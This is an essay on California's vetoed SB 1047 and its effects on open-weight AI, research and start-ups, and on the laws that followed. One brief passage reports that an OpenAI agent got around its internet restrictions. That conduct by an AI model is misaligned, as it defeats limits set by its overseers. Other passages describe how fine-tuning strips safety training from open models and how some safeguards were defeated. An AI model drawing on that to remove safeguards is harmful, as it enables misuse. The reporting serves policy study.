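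Vague standards are a bigger problem for a company that publishes its model's weights than for one that hosts the model. A host that discovers after launch that its safeguards are too weak can improve them for every user the same day. The company that publishes weights has to get the decision right the first time, under a standard that no court has yet explained.

Supporters answered that the bill allowed open releases. According to one of their explanatory pages, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a developer could open-source any covered model if it tested the model and reached a reasonable conclusion about its safety. That is a fair summary of the text, but it is difficult to say what a developer could reasonably conclude about a model whose safeguards strangers can remove.

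### Reasonable care when strangers can remove the safeguards

Trained refusals were easy to remove in 2024. In July, the month LeCun made his claim, the research group Palisade reported that it had stripped the safety training from the smaller Llama 3 model in one minute and from the version with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) in half an hour, using a single graphics chip. After results like these, a developer could not credibly have told a court that it expected trained refusals to protect the public once the weights were out.

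Losing a model's safeguards doesn't matter much if the model can't give anyone significant help with a critical harm, even after hostile fine-tuning. The developer could publish the model and show a court the test results.

OpenAI ran this kind of test in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. They reported that it still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level, and that it added little to what other open models could already do. The gpt-oss models cost far too little to train for SB 1047 to have covered them. But a company that ran the same test on a covered model and got the same result would have had a strong defence.

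SB 1047 would have made it much harder to publish a model that could give a terrorist significant help once its refusals were removed. A developer without a lasting safeguard would have had to withhold the weights or accept a serious risk of breaking the law. LeCun's prediction is right for such a model, though many supporters would have called that restriction the purpose of the bill.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, supported SB 1047. His support mattered because he had co-founded Creative Commons, which writes licences that let people share their work freely. In an essay for The Economist in July 2024, he argued that not all AI models should be freely available and that the danger of catastrophe grows with a model's capability. In August he joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in a public letter that described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation. Lessig distinguished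 the most capable open-weight models from open-source software in general, whereas LeCun grouped them together as "open source AI".

Bengio's fullest account of the difficulty with open weights is in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review he chairs. The February 2026 edition says that open models bring large benefits to research and business, especially for people with few resources, but that they can't be recalled, their safeguards can be removed, and people can use them where no company is monitoring. These problems are reasons for more care before release, which is roughly how SB 1047 divided the duties, but they don't show how a developer should judge a borderline case.

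Wiener's reply to critics was mostly about the shutdown duty, which he said did not apply to copies outside a developer's possession. He also gave open-source developers some say in how the state would apply the law. The April text would have created an advisory committee to consider tax credits for open models below the bill's thresholds. The final text gave open-source developers one of nine seats on the board that would approve regulations and guidance, so the board would have heard their objections before a standard took effect.

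Among releases that would have done no harm, LeCun's claim is most likely to be right about borderline models. A developer might test a model thoroughly, find only slight signs of danger and still worry that someone would invent a better fine-tuning method a year later. A court would probably not have blamed the developer for that, but its lawyers might still advise keeping the weights private, particularly if the company earned little from releasing them.

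### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

The developer's position would improve if it could build in safeguards that strangers can't easily remove. In August 2024, researchers including staff of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, described a way to train a model to resist hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. In December another team, including Princeton researchers, found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat this method. A developer that relied on the method in court would have had to explain why it ignored the December finding.

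More promising evidence came in August 2025 from researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They removed text about biological threats from the training data so that their models never learned it, rather than teaching finished models to refuse. The models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power needed for training.

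The filtered models could still use dangerous information, however, if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Fine-tuning on the 300 million tokens would also be cheap. It takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so at $1 per 10^18 operations, an attacker would spend less than $20 on computing for a model of this size. The real obstacle is finding so much specialised text and knowing which parts to trust, which would stop many amateurs but perhaps not a state laboratory.

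In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported that filtering training data works better as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Their models were tiny compared with the models SB 1047 would have covered, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at that scale.

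Filtering works better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A model can still be useful to most people without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but the skills needed to attack a computer system overlap heavily with ordinary programming. Removing them all would probably ruin the model for its main customers.

This research would have affected how courts applied the bill, because they could have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. In 2024, a company could truthfully have said that no lasting safeguard existed. By 2026, a company that published a model with dangerous biological knowledge would have had to explain why it had not tried a filter that costs so little. A company that used the filter could have published its model with more confidence than in 2024, provided that the model's hacking capabilities did not create a separate unreasonable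 risk.

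## Research, start-ups and the size thresholds

LeCun predicted that AI start-ups would "just die" and that university research on large models could not survive without open models. SB 1047 could have hurt start-ups and researchers directly, by giving them duties they couldn't afford, or indirectly, by leading Meta and other large developers to stop publishing models that these groups relied on. From 5 June 2024, the bill's size thresholds ruled out the direct effect for all but a few very well-funded start-ups. They didn't rule out the indirect effect, which depended on how large developers would have responded to the bill.

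### From benchmark scores to a $100 million floor

Under the bill's February text, a model didn't have to be large to be a covered model. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks, or standard tests, that the industry uses to compare its best models. Another clause added models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. The text set no minimum cost for covered models.

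These clauses would have applied to more developers every year, because the industry keeps getting the same performance from less computing. In March 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model with a tenth of the operations after a little more than two years. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price assumed earlier for the two modified copies, the training run would cost $10 million, which many start-ups could raise.

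The February text included an exemption that could have helped smaller developers. A developer could declare its planned model safe if the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model already declared safe. A university working a few years behind the leading companies might often have qualified, but someone there would have had to certify the judgement under penalty of perjury before training began.

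The rule on uniform prices could also have affected universities, because companies that rent out computing clusters often give researchers free or discounted time. The February text made no exception for this. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill expressly allowed cluster operators to favour academic institutions and non-commercial research. Wiener dropped the pricing rule in August.

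In the spring, Senate Judiciary Committee staff described a simpler version of the performance clause, covering models with "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. Wiener replaced it on 5 June with a cost test, under which a newly trained model was covered only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Earlier critics of the bill had good reason to worry about small developers. LeCun's remark about start-ups probably came later in June or soon after, when the $100 million threshold was already in the text.

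Under the bill's final text, a developer would have calculated training cost from its reasonable assessment of average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Donated computing would have counted at its market price, so a university with free time on a supercomputer could not have treated the cost as zero. The cost threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026.

The bill let the state revise the threshold for computing operations but not the minimum cost. It required the Government Operations Agency to update the operations threshold by the start of 2027, and every year after that, so that the bill applied to models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm. The June version had said "greatest risk", so the final wording gave officials somewhat more room. The agency had to consider input from academics and the open-source community.

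The power to change the computing threshold could hardly have brought universities under the bill, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost $10 million, so cutting the threshold to that level would have changed nothing. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million floor, so cheaper computing would have raised the size at which the bill applied. The committee's staff acknowledged that the Legislature might need to lower the floor if cheaper models became dangerous.

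### How large 10^26 operations is

In June the committee's staff wrote that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the computing needed to reach the bill's threshold. That figure was out of date five weeks later, on 23 July, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of 2024, and reported that training it had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Even this model was well below the threshold, though LeCun had said eleven days earlier that the bill would essentially kill open-source AI.

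| Training run or budget | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Cost at $1 per 10^18 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025), estimated by Epoch AI | About 5 × 10^26 | 500% | $500 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | $38 million |
| 300 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4% | $3.8 million |
| A $600,000 grant spent entirely on computing | 6 × 10^23 | 0.6% | $0.6 million |
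| Eight H100 chips running for a year | 10^23 | 0.1% | $0.1 million |

The chip figures are based on chips running around the clock at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, which is respectable for a large training run. The estimate for Grok 4, a closed model, is rough because leading companies now rarely publish their totals.

Princeton announced a cluster of 300 H100 chips in 2024, which was large for a university. Training a model with 10^26 operations on that cluster would take about 26 years, and a research group with eight of the chips would need about a thousand years. The $600,000 in the table was the maximum for a small National Science Foundation grant in core computer science, and it had to pay for students as well as machines. A typical academic group was therefore hundreds of times too small for the bill to apply to it.

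Public universities might have been exempt even if they could have afforded to train a model above the bill's size thresholds. Only a "person" could be a developer, and the definition, which Morgan Lewis reproduces, lists types of companies and associations, then "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is part of the state, so it probably fell outside the definition, though a lawyer could have argued that it was covered because its governing board is legally a corporation. Stanford is private, so it could not have claimed to be exempt on this ground.

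Some start-ups were rich enough to be covered. Musk's xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, and Safe Superintelligence, then a few months old, raised $1 billion in September. They would have owed the same duties as Google if they had trained a large enough model. But a company that can spend more than $100 million on computing for one model can also pay for safety tests and an auditor. The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, fairly stated that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have "little or no new duties".

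Under the final text of SB 1047, very large companies were nearly the only ones that would have had compliance costs, but opponents often described these costs as if every company would bear them. A critic quoted by Fitzmaurice, in *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, warned that "significant compliance costs" could deter start-ups from doing advanced research in California. UC Law SF's *Cal AI Safety Bill Expert Advisory* (2024) includes a similar concern, that the bill would reduce competition in a field dominated by "massive companies that will have no trouble absorbing the associated costs". The concern about competition makes more sense for a start-up planning its first model above the threshold, because it would have had to build a compliance department that its established rivals already had.

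Llama 3.1 was exempt, but Meta's next large model probably wouldn't have been. In late July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 4 would likely need almost ten times as much computing as Llama 3. That would have been up to 3.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Supporters correctly pointed out that the bill covered no existing model, but LeCun could reasonably reply that he was worried about the next one.

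### What developers had to do before training

LeCun's complaint about "regulating basic technology" is a separate matter from cost. He was right that SB 1047 regulated the development of AI as well as its applications. Before starting to train a covered model, section 22603(a) of the final text required a developer to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers;
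- be able to shut down the model promptly, including during training;
- write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test the model and when it would shut it down;
- put senior staff in charge of following the protocol;
- publish the protocol, with sensitive parts removed, and send that version to the Attorney General;
- take reasonable care over any other measures needed to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

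Internal research wasn't generally exempt from the later duties either. A developer would have had to assess risk and provide safeguards before using the model for any purpose "not exclusively related to" training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company that wanted its chemists to look for new drugs with an unreleased covered model, for example, would have had to carry out the assessment first.

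The February text prohibited developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. That came close to a ban on certain research. The final text did not prohibit training such a model, but it prohibited using or releasing one, with exceptions for training and evaluation.

Nobody had to approve the training either. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get permission from a government agency. A developer wrote its own plan, filed it and began, with no waiting period in which an official could refuse.

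Wiener started this early because a law that regulates only applications would not make a company protect a model's weights from theft during training. It also would not cover damage a model does while its developer is still testing it.

"Basic technology" still overstates how much of the field the bill would have regulated. A researcher who invented a new training method, published a data set, or tested an idea on a model a thousandth the size of a covered model would have had no duties under section 22603. Those duties would have applied to a few companies carrying out the world's largest training runs.

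### How open models could have dried up

The argument that the bill would end academic research is therefore almost entirely about models that other people publish. Fei-Fei Li made this argument in Fortune in August. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, quotes her asking how universities would train the next generation of AI leaders without "the proper models and data" and warning of a "death knell" for academic AI. She was wrong about the kill switch, but her point about access deserves an answer.

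Her prediction and LeCun's would have come true only if fear of liability had made large developers withhold their weights, nobody else could have offered comparable models, and researchers and start-ups could not have managed with the models that were left.

Some evidence from 2024 suggested that developers would have withheld their weights under SB 1047, but most of it came from the companies themselves. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would jeopardize open models, but it opposed the bill and so had an incentive to say this. Its behaviour in Europe was more persuasive. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable. This showed that Meta would withhold an open model over legal uncertainty, although its main worry was privacy law,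 and leaving out one region is a smaller step than giving up open releases everywhere.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, thought the precaution unjustified. In an August letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she cited a new federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. The report is good evidence about the models of 2024, which SB 1047 did not regulate, but much weaker evidence about covered models, since none existed yet.

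The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* replies that if liability tipped a developer's decision against releasing a model, this could "only be because the developer itself believes the risk" of catastrophe is too high. This goes too far, because a company also has to consider the cost of defending a lawsuit it would win and the chance that a jury gets the facts wrong. If it gives the model away, even a modest legal risk could outweigh what it earns from the release. A company might therefore withhold a model it believes is safe.

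Opponents sometimes made a milder prediction than LeCun's. Signatories of the coalition letter published by R Street accepted that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but expected open models near the frontier to be phased out gradually. That prediction fits the thresholds much better than a sudden end to open source does.

In 2024 Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Nvidia in California all published model weights, but none of their models used as much computing in training as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta was the obvious candidate to publish a model above the bill's computing threshold. If it had stopped publishing weights, researchers would probably have gone without an open model of that size for a while.

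But the bill would have left companies a lot of room to release models below the threshold. The final text defined a derivative as a copy of a covered model, so a smaller model that a company trained separately was not a derivative, even if the company trained it on a covered model's answers. Meta could have kept its largest model private and published smaller ones trained on its answers. Google was already doing something similar, charging for its Gemini models while giving away the much smaller Gemma models.

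Later in August, Lofgren's Democratic colleagues on the House Science Committee raised a different worry in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. They wrote that the bill would encourage developers to keep highly capable systems closed, and that much of the open-source ecosystem might move to another jurisdiction. Such a move would have been bad for California's economy, but it is hard to see how it would have ended academic research, since a student in Berkeley can download a model from Paris or Hangzhou as easily as one from Menlo Park. The bill also covered foreign developers, but California would have struggled to collect damages from a laboratory with no office or assets in the United States.

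Many people on both sides agreed that open weights matter to research. Mozilla, writing with EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told Wiener that open models reduce barriers for start-ups, small businesses and academic institutions. The coalition letter mentioned interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers can't do that with a closed model that only accepts questions and returns text. They also need the weights to study how easily fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, the kind of work SB 1047 would have required developers to take into account.

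It is less clear how much of this research needed models above the threshold. Models already published would have stayed available, and interpretability researchers often choose small ones because they are easier to study. Many groups could not have run a covered model anyway. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory in its standard format, more than the 640 gigabytes on eight H100 chips. Compression can roughly halve that requirement, but a model trained with several times as much computing would probably have been larger.

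The loss would have grown with time. By 2027, researchers limited to open models from 2024 could have said little about abilities found only in newer systems, and independent scientists would have had to rely on whatever access companies chose to give them. This might have weakened safety research especially, because outsiders are the most likely to publish flaws that a company would prefer to keep quiet. The harm would have been serious, but far short of ending university research on large models.

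Start-ups could more easily have replaced open models with paid access to closed ones. Losing the best open models would still have hurt some businesses, because open weights let a start-up avoid depending on a supplier that can raise its prices or launch a competing product. Companies that had to run a model on their own machines, for example to keep medical records private, would have been left with older or smaller ones. A start-up that only built an app on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would hardly have been affected.

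### Academics for and against

University researchers took public positions on both sides. In early August, faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, joined by postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. According to CalChamber, they described their perspective as "researcher-centric" and predicted that the bill would discourage open releases and harm research. They also objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and to basing a law on assessments of what a model might be able to do.

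The objection about science resembles Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that auditors had no standard measures of safety. It also casts doubt on the bill's benefits, since requiring tests that measure little would have protected nobody.

The signatories also worried about the "insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". Zuckerberg's forecast supports this concern if they meant that the exemption for existing models would soon stop helping Meta. But if they meant that the bill would eventually cover models trained by universities, the $100 million floor made that very unlikely.

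The Chamber's description of the bill is less reliable than its quotations. On 9 August, the Chamber still wrote that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training and that the new regulator would sit in the Department of Technology. Both details come from versions that the June amendments had replaced. The researchers may have read a newer text, but anyone who relied on the Chamber's article would have expected the bill to burden developers more than it then did.

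About 80 academics signed the letter supporting the bill. They included Stuart Russell, the statistician Bin Yu and the digital forensics expert Hany Farid, all from Berkeley, and more than a dozen of the university's doctoral students and postdocs. The statement against the bill also had signatories from Berkeley. The supporters wrote that many of them worked with open and closed models "on a daily basis", so they would have cared about losing access. They compared withholding some weights to decisions scientists sometimes make in other fields that a line of research is too dangerous to pursue.

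Some supporters were lawyers and philosophers, who would have lost less than engineers from a shortage of open models. But enough of them did technical work to make LeCun's claim look doubtful as a description of what academics expected. Researchers who opposed the bill predicted damage to their work, while those who favoured it thought the damage would be small or worth accepting.

### CalCompute

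In return, Wiener offered universities and start-ups access to CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. In his statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wrote that it would let start-ups, researchers and community groups "participate in the development of large-scale AI systems". The February text would have required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster, which would focus mainly on research into the safe deployment of large models.

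By August, the bill's plan for the CalCompute cluster had been scaled back. Under the final text, a consortium of 14 people from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and other bodies would have written a framework for the cluster and reported to the Legislature by 1 January 2026. The consortium would have had to try to place CalCompute within the University of California. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, opponents complained that the project had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never be built.

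They were right about the final text, but the earlier versions hadn't guaranteed a cluster either. Under the February version, the CalCompute section would have taken effect only if the Legislature funded it in the state budget. New York, by comparison, committed up to $275 million of public money to a similar project, Empire AI, in 2024.

A cluster also could not have replaced open weights. If Meta had withheld its next model, researchers with free computing could have studied older models and trained medium-sized ones, but matching even Llama 3.1 405B would have taken a single training run with about $38 million of computing. CalCompute would have been most useful alongside open models, because it would have given academics machines big enough to run them. The Legislature revived the plan in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. As before, the plan called for a consortium to write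 a framework and depended on future funding.

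## What happened after the veto

The veto left LeCun's predictions untested, because they were about what would happen if SB 1047 became law. It also left untested Daniel Kokotajlo's opposite prediction, which Lovely quotes, that the feared stifling of AI progress would "fail to materialize" if the bill passed.

Although SB 1047 never took effect, later events bear indirectly on the dispute. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have put duties on many of the same developers, and Meta has released a leading model without publishing its weights. In September 2024, LeCun said the bill's supporters had a distorted view of what AI would soon be able to do. That claim didn't depend on the bill, so the events of 2026 can test it directly.

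### The laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office promised "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation. The law took effect in January 2026.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Liability for harm |
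|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Take reasonable care against critical harms; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk; be able to shut models down; hire auditors | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Yes, if the developer broke a duty |
| SB 53, California (January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | None added |
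| RAISE Act, New York (January 2027) | Similar to SB 53, with more detail and faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | None added |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025) | Document the model; for the largest, also test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the Act itself |

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the $100 million cost test with a revenue test. Its main duties fall on companies that train models above that threshold and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires these companies to publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. The companies choose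 the tests and the standards themselves, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty if they don't follow them.

Wiener accepted that a company with no safety policy could simply admit it. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast recorded after Newsom signed the law, he said he expected few or no companies to do so because of the "blowback".

In the earlier example of an attack on the power grid, a developer that skipped its own tests could have owed $620 million under SB 1047 for a first violation, nearly all of it in damages. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek at most $1 million per violation and no damages. The attack might not count as a catastrophic risk, because SB 53 includes cyberattacks only when a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". That wording doesn't cover an attacker who gets instructions from a model and carries them out himself.

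San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* divides SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty by 50 casualties to get $20,000 per life. That figure is misleading because the penalty is for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, or for making a false statement, not for the deaths themselves. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law, so victims can still sue for negligence and cite the developer's published framework.

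Start-ups have less to fear from SB 53 than they had from SB 1047. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a large enough model still has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, which Wiener called "a more limited obligation" in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. But the penalty clause covers only large developers. The Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the law would regulate: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

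The rules on open weights changed even more. SB 53 has no category for derivatives, and staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025 that the bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. A company that publishes weights must produce the same kind of report as one that hosts its model. Its framework must still address the risk that a release will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, including through what strangers might do with a copy. The company largely decides how much caution that risk calls for.

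New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The agreed version requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It exempts accredited universities doing academic research and gives victims no right to sue.

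### Europe's heavier duties

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, carries "systemic risk". Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, was trained with far more than that. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum fine is about $6 billion.

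The European Commission treated modified copies much as SB 1047 did. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 1047 set the threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of its 10^26 threshold for training an original model.

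The AI Act doesn't entitle victims to damages, and in 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. But the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so a company can owe compensation for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, which is a stricter standard than SB 1047's. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that publishes a model to support its business might struggle to qualify.

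Europe is the nearest thing to a test of whether heavy duties stop open releases, and the early evidence is mixed. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, four months after the duties for general-purpose models began. But Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld the models from people and companies based in the EU, and in July Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, citing legal uncertainty. Meta's conduct supports LeCun's side on one point, that legal risk can lead a company to restrict an open model, but Mistral's release makes it harder to argue that such regulation ends open releases altogether.

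### Why Wiener left liability out

Wiener attributed the omission mainly to what could become law. He told the podcast hosts that SB 1047 had been "a liability law" under which a developer that skipped its safety tests could be liable if something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, so SB 53 became a transparency law. In July 2025, when he announced the amendments that added the new duties, he ended a social media post with the words "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

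When Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, asked Wiener for his message to Newsom, Wiener also said that the governor had "laid out a path, and we followed that path". Newsom's veto message did not mention liability. Wiener was referring mostly to the work of a group that Newsom convened after the veto, which included Fei-Fei Li and published its recommendations in June 2025. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's report contained no serious discussion of legal liability.

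Wiener started SB 53 with the two parts of SB 1047 he considered least controversial, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and added the disclosure rules after the working group reported. According to staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he then narrowed the bill with concessions to opponents, including dropping independent audits planned from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the amended bill 57–7 and the Senate 29–8.

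Liability wasn't the only thing dropped, so it is hard to say how much its removal helped. Wiener never told either interviewer that making developers liable had been a mistake, but he told Zeff he wasn't surprised that the large companies were less hostile to a transparency bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a Meta spokesman called it "a step in that direction", meaning towards regulation that balances safety with innovation.

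Removing liability didn't satisfy everyone. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 53 put start-ups at a disadvantage and that lawmakers should "not dictate how technologists build technology", according to DeepLearning.AI's *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills in less than one month*. This is almost the same as LeCun's complaint about "regulating basic technology". So at least some opponents objected to regulating development itself, separately from the fear of being held liable for other people's crimes.

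Supporters of regulation had the opposite complaint. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 1047 would have provided for outside audits and let the Attorney General read unredacted protocols.

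Wiener thought people on both sides had misread his first bill. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that opponents had described something "way bigger and more expansive" than SB 1047, while some supporters had projected their own hopes onto it. The bill was still being exaggerated in 2025, when Zeff wrote that it would have made companies liable for "any harms caused by their AI models", without mentioning fault or the duties a developer would have had to break.

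SB 53 supports Kokotajlo's prediction only weakly, if at all. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing more capable models since it took effect, so a safety law for frontier developers need not stifle them. But SB 53 lacks the rule that opponents of SB 1047 feared most.

The clearest slowdowns of 2026 came from the companies' own safety failures. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got around its internet restrictions. Wiener had anticipated something like this in 2025, when Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked him how he knew SB 53 would not stifle innovation. He replied that if something went "badly awry" without rules in place, the reaction could do more to squelch innovation.

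### Open-weight models since 2024

Opponents quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* feared that SB 1047 would lead Meta to close its models. Meta partly did so even though the bill was vetoed. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, without releasing the weights.

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta might not open-source all its models. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and that publishing them might mainly help competitors. He didn't mention lawsuits in either explanation.

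SB 53 was already in force when Muse Spark came out, but it probably didn't cause Meta to withhold the weights, because it imposes much the same duties whether or not a company publishes them. Meta's retreat therefore shows that commercial and safety concerns can be enough to keep a model closed. It doesn't rule out an effect from liability, since a company already worried about helping its competitors might have stopped publishing weights earlier if it had also faced a possible lawsuit from the Attorney General.

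Meta still publishes some of its models but now keeps others closed, as Google has long done. On 10 August 2026 it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower barriers to such models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

Chinese companies filled much of the gap. DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason through problems step by step, in January 2025. Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K2 in July. These models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, so training them takes much less compute than training Llama 3.1 405B. The table estimates training compute as six times the active parameters times the number of training tokens, the rough rule used earlier for fine-tuning. The Llama 3.1 figure is Meta's own.

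| Open-weight model | Released | Operations in training | Share of SB 1047's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | About 3 × 10^24 | 3% |

None of these models would have been covered models under SB 1047, so for at least a year after the veto, developers could have released these prominent open models without any of the duties LeCun's side objected to. The Llama 4 models that Meta published used far less computing power than Llama 3.1 405B, contrary to Zuckerberg's forecast. The leading open models of 2026 might have been covered, since developers have continued to increase the computing power they use.

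By September 2026 Chinese companies also led in the quality of open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported that Xiaomi put its MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from test results, just ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58.

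In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year. In May 2026 it put the gap at about four months. It used different methods for the two estimates, so they aren't strictly comparable.

Start-ups and universities still had strong open models to download after Meta held back a leading model, which weakens LeCun's claim about them. Some American companies and public bodies will not use Chinese models for security reasons, so those models are an imperfect replacement for Meta's. The Chinese developers also had less reason than Meta to fear a Californian judgment, so they would probably have kept publishing models even if SB 1047 had become law.

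### Did the bill's supporters overestimate AI?

Some of the bill's supporters had been fairly specific about when AI risks might emerge before LeCun's September post, which VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* described as a public rebuke. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell wrote that the risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and Anthropic told Newsom in an August letter that serious misuse might be one to three years away.

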